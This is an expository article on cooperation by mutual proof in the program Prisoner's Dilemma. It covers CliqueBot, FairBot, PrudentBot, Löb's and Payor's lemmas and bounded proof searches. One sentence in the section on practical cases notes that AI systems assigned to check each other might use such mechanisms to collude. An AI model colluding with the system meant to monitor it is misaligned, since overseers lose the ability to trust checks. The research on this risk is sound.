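# Cooperation by mutual proof: whether it works in practice

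## What it means to cooperate on the strength of a proof

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists use it as the standard model of situations in which two parties would both gain by working together but each has its own reason not to. A small literature dating from the 1980s covers the case where the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose. Such a program can make its cooperation depend on a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate too, and theorems show that two programs of this kind do cooperate. Whether anyone could build real agents that cooperate this way is an open question.

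### The payoffs

The table gives player 1's payoff first and player 2's second. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the same payoffs.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so defection is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

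The payoffs already include everything the players care about. If defecting would make a player feel guilty or damage their reputation, the payoffs for defecting would be lower. The game is also played only once, so no one can punish a defector later. Appeals to trust or future dealings therefore give the players no reason to cooperate, and they can get 2 each only if something about the game itself changes.

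### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of an action. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a program game, each program receives the other's code, reads it, and must eventually stop and return "cooperate" or "defect". The players then collect the payoffs in the table. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

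Tennenholtz's example of a cooperative program fits on three lines. The later literature knows it as CliqueBot, or as IsMeBot.

```
CliqueBot, given the opponent's code:
    if the opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's code: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Two CliqueBots find that they match, cooperate, and earn 2 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, and a player facing defection can earn at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game. Reading code does not guarantee cooperation, however. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that ignore their input and always defect are also in equilibrium.

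Such games could arise in practice. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies them at Carnegie Mellon University, described one possible case in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. A charity could let an AI system decide where to donate and how much, and publish the system's code so that other donors can condition their giving on it. Cooperation can also be unwelcome, and Duclaux and colleagues study program games because two AI systems assigned to check each other might use the same mechanism to collude.

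CliqueBot can fail to cooperate with a copy of itself because of differences that shouldn't matter. If someone adds a comment to one copy, a note for human readers that the computer skips, the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and both players get 1. An extra space has the same effect. So does writing "if the codes differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which is the same rule in another order. Two people who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, as Oesterheld told Filan, but people who write complicated programs separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to produce identical ones.

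Loosening the test does not help much. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but would have to decide in advance which ones to include. Searching the opponent's code for words that suggest cooperation is worse. Oesterheld recalled that many entries in an early tournament did this, and that the winner contained the right words but defected.

### FairBot

What a player cares about is how the opponent will act, however its author happened to spell it. One could find out by running the opponent's program, but if both programs try this, each run starts another run and neither finishes. A proof can establish what a program will return without running it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a program on this idea, following an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, and named it FairBot. In the version with a limit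 k on the length of proofs it reads:

```
FairBot(k), given the opponent's code:
    search through all proofs of at most k symbols
    if one of them proves that the opponent, given FairBot(k)'s code, cooperates:
        cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Barasz and colleagues defined FairBot without such a limit. Oesterheld (2022) notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this version is not strictly a program, because no computation can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. With a limit, the search always ends. FairBot(k) is also called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", or DupocBot.

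FairBot(k) cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as k is large enough to include the short proof that the program cooperates. It defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that such a program cooperates.

The hard case is FairBot(k) against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other does, and neither can go first, so it seems that both searches must run to the limit and both copies must defect. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *AI cooperation in practice*, reduces the puzzle to the question of what a single program returns. The program searches a vast number of proofs for one showing that it returns 1, then returns 1 if it finds one and 0 if it does not.

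Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting the FairBot question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, some 95% wrongly expected the search to end without finding a proof and the program to defect. The usual reasoning is that a proof of cooperation would have to show that one copy proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end, which no proof of limited length could do.

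The two copies cooperate if k is large enough. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. For programs with a limited search, it relies on a version of the theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length.

### What a proof is, and what it is worth

A proof system consists of a formal language, some axioms, and rules for deriving new lines from earlier ones. A proof is a finite series of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the statement being proved. Papers on this subject usually use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code a program's text as a number and its run as a calculation, so "this program, given that input, cooperates" becomes a statement of arithmetic. The coding works for any programming language, so a FairBot written in Python can search for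 proofs about an opponent written in C++.

FairBot's safety depends on its proof system being sound, meaning that whatever the system proves is true. If the system is sound, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that really do cooperate with it, so its owner never gets 0. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. Two FairBots with a large enough k are therefore in equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them can get 2 by submitting a program that provably cooperates, but at most 1 by submitting one that defects. If the system is unsound, one false proof is enough to give a defector 3 and FairBot's owner 0. FairBot's designer assumes soundness, and the program does not test for it.

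Agents that reason about each other's proofs need a way to express provability inside the proof system, and logicians write this with a box. If P is a statement, □P states that P is provable, and □ₖP states that P is provable in at most k symbols. □ₖP is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so whether the system can prove □ₖP is a separate question from whether a proof of P exists. Let P be "the opponent cooperates", and suppose FairBot's search fails. Then P has no proof of k symbols or fewer. This does not prove that the opponent defects, because the opponent may well cooperate for reasons that take more than k symbols to write out. Duclaux and colleagues explain that the system can prove for any particular k and P that such a search fails, but that proof may itself be longer than k. An agent with the same limit may therefore be unable to prove that another agent's search will fail.

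The limit k is the proof budget. It counts symbols rather than lines because, as Critch remarks, a three-line proof is no use if its first line would not fit on any physical computer. Critch and colleagues illustrate the budget's effect with a program that reverses FairBot's rule, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. With a budget of 10 symbols, it cooperates with a program that always defects and gets 0, because even a proof that this opponent defects takes more than 10 symbols. With a billion symbols, roughly 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects against the same opponent.

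Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking one. To check a proof, a program confirms that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule, which takes modest effort even when the proof is long. The search in Critch and colleagues' definitions is deliberately crude. It generates every possible text in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length. An alphabet of 50 symbols yields about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols, far more than any computer will ever examine, and a 100-symbol proof is very short. Critch and colleagues observe that if the search tries the right proof first, both agents finish in a fraction of a second.

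### Verifying a program

In software engineering, formal verification means giving a machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Critch and colleagues therefore describe FairBot and its relatives as "formal verifier agents". The specification FairBot checks its opponent against is "given FairBot(k)'s code, the opponent cooperates".

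A formal proof guarantees only the statement that was specified, which may not be the one intended. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a tool for proving inequalities that delivers a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician meant, because the request was misstated. The same can happen between agents. "The program returns the word *cooperate*" is easy to state for a three-line program. For an agent that moves money or negotiates a contract, someone has to specify which of its many possible actions count as cooperating. If they specify the wrong set, a valid proof that the agent will cooperate does not protect anyone relying on it.

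Every verified result also has a trusted base, which is everything the result depends on that is assumed correct without proof. It includes the soundness of the proof system, the software that checks the proof, the formal account of what the programming language's instructions do, and the machine that runs the program. Duclaux and colleagues checked their theorems about FairBot and similar programs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so a reader who accepts those theorems relies on Lean's kernel, the component that does the checking. The kernel is small, and the programs are only a few lines each.

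### What "works in practice" requires

For two real agents to earn 2 each on the strength of a proof, six things have to be in place.

1. Each agent needs a suitable condition for cooperating, one that keeps it from being exploited and that the agents it ought to cooperate with can meet. FairBot's is only one candidate, and it gives up a point against a program that always cooperates, where defecting would have earned 3.
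2. A proof that the condition holds must exist within the budget. "Large enough k" is a promise without a number, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem.
3. The agent must have a way to obtain that proof, by a search much better than the alphabetical one or from someone who already has it. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that two FairBots could run on an ordinary retail computer and halt in mutual cooperation, but they left it to others to show.
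4. Someone must verify a real agent. The theorems concern programs whose whole text fits on an index card, and no one would entrust a negotiation to one of those.
5. The verified code must be the code that acts. Suppose a player can swap in a different program without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players can always do this, whatever action they want to substitute, the only outcomes in equilibrium (leaving randomized choices aside) are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection, however good the proofs were.
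6. The total cost must stay below the gain. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, so a player who spends more than 1 unit on specifications, proofs, verification and guarantees would have done better to defect.

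## Choosing the condition for cooperation

An agent's condition for cooperating determines which agents it can cooperate with and whether any can exploit it. Barasz and colleagues compared several conditions, assuming that programs can search through proofs of any length. Under this assumption, the outcome of a match depends only on which proofs exist, and a short calculation is enough to find it. If proof length were limited, theorems about the programs would also depend on messy estimates of how long each proof is.

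### Löb's theorem and two FairBots

The programs search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, or PA. Write □P → P for "if P is provable in PA, then P". Löb's theorem is the following fact about PA, which also holds for stronger systems that include it:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Anyone who trusts PA believes □P → P for every sentence P, but Levine stresses that Löb's theorem concerns what PA can prove about itself. PA can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb proved his theorem using a sentence that refers to its own provability.

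For two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if PA proves B, so □B → A. The second cooperates if PA proves A, so □A → B.
2. If PA proved "A and B", it would prove each half, and both searches would succeed. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. PA can verify both of these steps, because they involve only what the two programs' code does. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
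4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates. Both cooperate, and their owners get 2 each.

The argument does not require tracing one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning about the first, so the regress that most of Critch's audiences expected does not arise. It also does not require the two programs' texts to match. Barasz and colleagues point out that the FairBots may even code their proofs as numbers in different ways.

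According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate because each acts on finding a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. Mutual defection would also be consistent with their rule, since both would defect if neither search succeeded. Duclaux and colleagues prove that swapping the two actions everywhere in both programs' code also swaps the outcome. In their setting, two copies of the reversed FairBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, therefore defect against each other if the budget is large enough, although their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

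### Working out a match level by level

A single use of Löb's theorem doesn't settle every match, but a mechanical method can determine the outcome for a large class of programs. Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if its action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions, either toward the program itself or toward certain simpler programs. FairBot is a modal agent, as are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two programs differently when their texts differ, even if they behave identically.

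The rule of a modal agent is a formula of provability logic, the logic of sentences built from the box and ordinary connectives such as "and", "not" and "if". FairBot's formula is

FairBot cooperates ↔ □(the opponent cooperates),

where ↔ means "exactly when". To find the outcome of a match, one assigns every sentence a truth value at level 0, then at level 1, and so on:

- At level 0, every sentence that begins with a box is true.
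- At any higher level, □P is true if P is true at all lower levels.
- "And", "not" and "if" have their usual meaning within each level.

After a few levels the values stop changing, and the value a sentence settles on is its actual value. Every mention of the opponent's action is inside a box, so each level depends only on the levels below it. The calculation therefore isn't circular and has exactly one result.

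At level 0, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, a possibility that PA cannot disprove. At level 1, a contradiction is no longer provable, because it is false at level 0. PA proves a sentence of this kind exactly when the sentence is true at every level. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves it when it is true from level 1 upward. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and proves whatever is true from level 2 upward.

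| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false |
| FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | true |

When FairBot meets a copy, each program cooperates exactly when □(the other cooperates) is true. At level 0 both boxes are true, so both programs cooperate. At level 1 both boxes are true again because both programs cooperate at level 0. The same happens at every later level, which agrees with the result from Löb's theorem.

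Against DefectBot, FairBot's box is true at level 0, as every box is. But DefectBot's cooperation is false at level 0, so FairBot's box is false from level 1 upward and FairBot defects. Arbital's *Modal combat* gives the same result, because FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to "PA proves a contradiction", which is false.

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove it, because the "true" at level 0 in the second row means that the defection does not hold at every level. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates, and cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, as PA+1 does.

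### PrudentBot

FairBot's weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that it gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks FairBot is right to repay trust is treating the opponent too much like a person. Their deliberately silly example is someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

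A program that cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot must be able to distinguish them. It cannot do so by examining only how each opponent responds to it. Suppose a modal agent X bases its action only on that response and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with X, as CooperateBot does, so X cannot distinguish them and cooperates with both. Barasz and colleagues prove generally that any modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot and consults no third program also cooperates with CooperateBot.

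Their PrudentBot therefore uses DefectBot as a test case.

```
PrudentBot, given the opponent's code:
    if PA proves that the opponent, given PrudentBot's code, cooperates
    and PA+1 proves that the opponent, given DefectBot's code, defects:
        cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

CooperateBot passes the first test and fails the second, so PrudentBot defects and its owner gets 3. DefectBot fails the first test.

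PrudentBot's second test uses PA+1 because PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can never prove that a sentence has no proof. Such a proof would show that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Oesterheld makes the same point about the other proof-based programs. Without assuming consistency, one cannot prove that such a program fails to cooperate, whoever its opponent is.

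| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true |
| The same match, with PA in both tests | true | false | false |

PrudentBot's second test, written as a sentence about PA, is □(if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot). When PrudentBot plays against itself, the conditional in the brackets is true at every level. At level 0 it is true because "PA is consistent" is false, and from level 1 upward it is true because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, as the first row shows. The second test therefore always succeeds, which leaves only the first. The first is FairBot's test, so two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason that two FairBots do. A PrudentBot and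 a FairBot cooperate by the same calculation.

If PA replaces PA+1, the second test becomes □(the opponent defects against DefectBot). The bracketed sentence is false at level 0, so the box is false from level 1 upward. The two programs defect against each other and their owners get 1 each, although their conduct toward DefectBot has not changed.

The extra axiom adds little risk. Only the first test protects PrudentBot's owner from getting 0, and that test relies on PA alone. If PA+1 proved something false, PrudentBot might cooperate with an unconditional cooperator and get 2 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues note that the second test can use a much stronger system, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more partners without any loss of safety. Oesterheld lists as an open question whether the test still works when proofs have a limited length.

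PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against FairBot and PrudentBot, but no condition is best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues give a less contrived example, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot score 1.

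An opponent can also exploit a test case by recognizing the program used in it. JustBot, another of the paper's examples, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents treat it and FairBot alike. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates, and so get 3. An opponent could pass PrudentBot's second test by recognizing DefectBot's text, but PrudentBot would lose less than JustBot, since its first test still requires the opponent to cooperate with PrudentBot itself.

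### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

In 2023 Andrew Critch publicized a lemma by James Payor that can take the place of Löb's theorem in these arguments. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, applied it to groups. The lemma is:

> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof takes six lines, and PA proves each of them.

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whatever else holds.
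2. □x → □(□x → x). A proof of x, combined with line 1, gives a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA has just proved line 4, so line 4 is provable.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would complete the proof at line 4. Payor's proof doesn't need it, because line 5 is exactly the antecedent of the assumption in line 3. A reader of Critch's post gave a still shorter proof, which carries over to levels. Suppose x is false at some level. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is also false there, so at some lower level □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at this second level, the same reasoning gives a third, lower level where x is false. But □x is true at the second level, so x must be true at the third, which is a contradiction.

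Critch applies the lemma to the sentence E, "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning "if everyone's cooperation were provable, everyone would cooperate". If all members can find a proof of □E → E, they all cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, E follows. Critch states the theorem for three agents, each with its own extension of PA. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), he calls a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever its cooperation is verified. Its members cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy, and the lemma shows that they can verify this.

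The main gain is simplicity. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the argument, compared with about 18 for one that has to prove Löb's theorem first. The argument also doesn't need a specially built self-referential sentence. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) explains that the proof uses only two principles about provability: if the system proves P, it also proves that P is provable, and a proof of "if P then Q" together with a proof of P yields a proof of Q. Löb's theorem also requires the system to be able to prove □P → □□P about itself.

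The new conditions produce the same behavior as FairBot's, at least when proofs are unlimited. Payor's condition for two players is to cooperate on a proof of "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that this is FairBot's condition in another form. To check this, let k be the first level at which the opponent's cooperation is false. Up to and including level k, both FairBot and Payor's agent cooperate. At level k the agent's cooperation is provable but the opponent's cooperation is false, so the conditional is false, and the agent defects from the next level on, as FairBot does. The same calculation works for CIMCIC, a program described by Oesterheld that cooperates on a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

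A condition with an "if" in it carries a risk that FairBot's does not, because a conditional is also true when its first half is false. An agent that could prove "my cooperation is not provable" would thereby prove Payor's condition and cooperate, even with DefectBot. PA cannot prove this when proofs may be any length, so the unlimited agent is safe. But a system can prove that a search with a fixed limit fails. A version with budgets would have to keep its main search too short to find a proof that the limited search inside the condition fails.

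Payor's lemma may also suit agents that deal in probabilities, as most real ones would. Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, explains why Löb's theorem does not. If the box means "I believe", the theorem implies that anyone who believes that their belief in x would be accurate already believes x. This is wrong for degrees of belief, because a person can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski conjectured that some version of Payor's lemma survives in many theories of self-referential probability, but called his own theorem very limited evidence for this. Two years later he still did not know how to turn the lemma into a decision procedure for uncertain agents. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

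### How alike the agents must be

Demski also objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is "very fragile". Whether an agent reasons in PA or in PA+1 can decide whether two agents cooperate, even though the choice should hardly matter if we are confident that both are sound.

Barasz and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They show that two FairBots can cooperate while using different formal systems, provided the systems share a common core in which Löb's argument works. The two systems can even contradict each other, as when one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses a system with the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

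PrudentBot is less tolerant. Suppose it meets a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA+1 proves a contradiction, and PA+1 cannot rule that out. Its defection against DefectBot therefore begins at level 2, while PrudentBot's second test requires it from level 1. As a result, PrudentBot defects, the FairBot finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and both owners get 1. Yet both programs are unexploitable and cooperate with their own copies, and this FairBot differs from the ordinary one only in using a slightly stronger proof system. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a similar program that cooperates if it finds a proof that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. PrudentBot defects against that program too.

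Using PA+2 for PrudentBot's second test fixes this match, but no such fix works against every program. For example, a FairBot could have an extra clause in its condition, "and PA is consistent". Anyone who trusts PA would expect this program to act like FairBot. But PA cannot prove the extra clause, so an ordinary FairBot never finds a proof that the program cooperates, and the two defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues define a series of such programs, each with a stronger clause than the last. They report, without printing the proof, that for every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a point in the series beyond which the agent reaches mutual cooperation with none of the programs.

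Oesterheld shows that FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot cooperate with one another, although different people proposed them. He takes this as a sign that such programs are robust to the choice of approach. However, FairBot and CIMCIC use two forms of the same condition, and all three programs test for cooperation in the same proof system, PA. His results therefore show that the wording of a condition can vary, but they do not address Demski's worry about the strength of the proof system. People who write such agents separately would still have to agree on a system, though this is much easier than agreeing on a program's text, as CliqueBot requires.

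### Comparing the three programs

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with | exact copies of itself | any program that provably cooperates with it, including CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot | programs that provably cooperate with it and provably defect against DefectBot, including FairBot and PrudentBot |
| Owner's payoff against CooperateBot | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Can an opponent exploit it? | no | no, if PA is sound | no, if PA is sound |
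| What it must prove | nothing; it compares texts | that the opponent cooperates with it | the same, and in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot |

PrudentBot has the best results of the three against this set of opponents, but it also has the most demanding condition for cooperation. An opponent's author must make two facts provable, and one of them concerns a match against DefectBot that may never take place. Requiring the extra proof is worthwhile only if unconditional cooperators are common enough, since PrudentBot scores 2 against FairBot or a copy of itself, as FairBot would.

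Two of the 2014 paper's six authors wrote a program that checked its results, including PrudentBot's cooperation with itself and with FairBot. The checking is easy because provability logic is decidable, which means a computer can always work out whether one of its formulas is true. Duclaux and colleagues cite a more recent check, the ModalAgents library (Berns, 2026), which formalizes the 2014 agents in the proof language Lean. Like the earlier program, it sets no limit on proof length.

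The 2014 evaluator takes two modal formulas and computes the value they settle on. It does not take ordinary source code, so someone must first establish which formula describes a given program. Unlike FairBot and PrudentBot, it does not search for proofs in arithmetic. When it computes that two PrudentBots cooperate, the necessary proofs exist, but they could be any length. Barasz and colleagues warned that even versions of these bots with a finite search might need intractably long computations.

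## Fitting the proof into a finite budget

The 2014 results about FairBot and PrudentBot used unlimited proof searches. Some readers objected to this and worried that not everything would carry over to finite computations, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers worked on the results. The worry was reasonable, because a program with a budget of k symbols needs a proof that fits within k symbols. Raising k does not obviously help, because k is part of the program's code. A FairBot with a larger budget is a different program, and its cooperation needs a different proof.

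Critch (2016) settled the question for two FairBots by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) presented this version in a journal as a theorem about any proof system with limited resources, such as verification software. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he concluded that infinite computing power did not cause these agents' strange behavior.

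### What the steps of a proof cost

The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem and keeps count of symbols along the way. It uses three operations on proofs.

- **Combining.** Suppose a proof of P takes a symbols and a proof of "if P then Q" takes b. Writing one after the other and adding the line Q gives a proof of Q. Its length is a + b plus the length of Q.
- **Filling in a number.** Suppose one proof of N symbols establishes the statement P[k] for every number k. To get P[k] for a particular k, one substitutes that number, which in binary has about log₂k digits. The result is a proof of N symbols plus a small multiple of log₂k. For a million, log₂k is about 20, and for a trillion it is about 40.
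- **Checking.** Suppose P has a proof of n symbols, so that □ₙP is true. A proof of □ₙP can go through the first proof line by line and confirm that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule. Critch writes e(n) for the greatest length this can take.

Bounded Löb's theorem needs checking to be reasonably cheap. For every constant c, the cost e(c × log₂k) must be smaller than k once k is large enough. The theorem then runs as follows:

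> If a system proves □ₖP[k] → P[k] for all k above some number, then it proves P[k] for all k above some threshold.

The proof uses an intermediate length m, which depends on k. m must grow faster than any fixed multiple of log₂k, while m + e(m) stays well below k. If checking a proof of n symbols takes 100n symbols, for example, m can be the square root of k.

1. Construct a sentence L[k] that is equivalent to "if L[k] has a proof of at most m symbols, then P[k]". Gödel's method for writing sentences that refer to themselves supplies one, and the system proves the equivalence for every k at once.
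2. Suppose L[k] does have a proof of at most m symbols. Combining that proof with the equivalence gives a proof of □ₘL[k] → P[k], which exceeds m by only a small multiple of log₂k.
3. Checking the supposed proof of L[k] gives a proof of □ₘL[k] that has at most e(m) symbols.
4. Combining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of P[k]. Its length is at most m + e(m) plus a multiple of log₂k.
5. If k is large enough, this total is below k. So □ₖP[k] is true, and P[k] follows from the theorem's assumption.
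6. Steps 2 to 5 have established that if L[k] has a proof of at most m symbols, then P[k]. That is equivalent to L[k], so L[k] is true for all large k. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it has a single proof, of some fixed length N, that L[k] holds for all large k.
7. Filling in a particular k gives a proof of L[k] with N symbols plus a multiple of log₂k. If k is large enough, this is less than m. So L[k] has a proof of at most m symbols after all, and by step 6 P[k] follows.

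Without the lengths, these steps are the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem. Step 3 becomes □L → □□L, which Payor's proof doesn't need. The bounded version adds only the requirement that k be large enough for two steps. In step 5 the proof of P[k] must fit under k, and in step 7 the proof of L[k] must fit under m.

### Two FairBots with a budget

Let P[k] be the statement "FairBot(k), given its own code, cooperates". FairBot(k) searches every text of at most k symbols, so if P[k] has a proof of that length, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates. So □ₖP[k] → P[k] holds for every k, and the system can prove this from the program's code. By the theorem, the system then proves P[k] for every k above some threshold. For those k, each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both owners get 2.

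The proof they find is much shorter than the budget. One general proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold, and a particular k adds only its digits. Raising the budget from a million symbols to a trillion adds about 20 binary digits wherever the proof mentions k. The budget must be large because of step 5, which concerns a longer, hypothetical proof that contains a check of another proof. The argument works only if that longer proof would also fit within FairBot(k)'s budget, even though the program never needs to find it.

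Some programs need room in the budget for extra lines of proof. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A proof that both players cooperate needs a few more lines to reach this conditional. Critch and colleagues therefore use a version of the theorem whose assumption covers only proofs of up to k/2 symbols, which leaves the other half of the budget for the extra lines. They conclude that for large k CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot.

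The theorem also covers programs that act at random. Critch and colleagues describe one that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds a proof, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. As with FairBot, a proof that the program cooperates with probability at least q would make that true when it faces a copy of itself. Two copies with a large enough budget therefore each cooperate with probability q. If their random choices are independent, both cooperate with probability q². In the payoff table used here, each owner's expected payoff is 1 + q, or 1.9 when q is 0.9.

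### Cooperation between agents that do not match

Critch's cooperation theorem applies to a whole class of agents, which he calls G-fair. G is an increasing function that sets how much extra proof an agent will consider when its opponent's code is long. An agent with parameter k is G-fair if the system can prove the following about it, for an opponent whose code has ℓ symbols:

> The agent cooperates with the opponent if there is a proof, at most k + G(ℓ) symbols long, that the opponent cooperates with the agent.

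The allowance G(ℓ) is needed because a proof about a program has to name the program, and a longer program has a longer name. According to the theorem, any two G-fair agents cooperate if both have large enough parameters and G grows fast enough compared with the work needed to check proofs.

The reasoning extends the argument for two FairBots. Let P be "both agents cooperate", and suppose P has a proof somewhat shorter than either agent's budget. A few more lines turn it into separate proofs that each agent cooperates. Each agent then finds the proof it was looking for, so both cooperate and P is true. Bounded Löb's theorem therefore applies to P.

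CliqueBot requires its opponent to have the same text, whereas G-fairness constrains only how an agent responds to a proof. Two G-fair agents may therefore be written by people who have never met, in different programming languages and with different budgets. Adding a comment to one of them doesn't change the outcome, as long as its budget is still large enough. Critch describes this kind of cooperation as "much more robust and agnostic of the opponent's implementation" than a test for identical code.

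G-fairness does not protect an agent's owner from exploitation, though, because the definition covers only what the agent does when a proof exists. CooperateBot is G-fair for every G, since it always cooperates, yet any defector can score 3 against it. FairBot is safe because it also defects when it finds no proof, which the definition does not require. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. The theorem therefore does not determine the outcome of PrudentBot's matches.

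Being willing to cooperate also doesn't help an agent unless a short proof can show that it will. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot defects against opponents written in "spaghetti code", code too tangled for a limited search to analyze, even if they would have cooperated. They see this as an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write agents that others can understand. It also means that an author whose agent cooperates with FairBot can get 0, because the code is so hard to reason about that FairBot finds no proof and defects.

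### The cost of checking a proof

The theorem depends on how quickly e(n) grows. Critch and colleagues assume that it grows linearly, so that some constant times the length of any proof is enough for its check. They base this on practical experience, in which a computer can check a proof in a realistic formal system in time proportional to the proof's length. But the argument needs a formal proof, inside the system, that the check succeeds, and that proof has to describe the checking in the system's own language.

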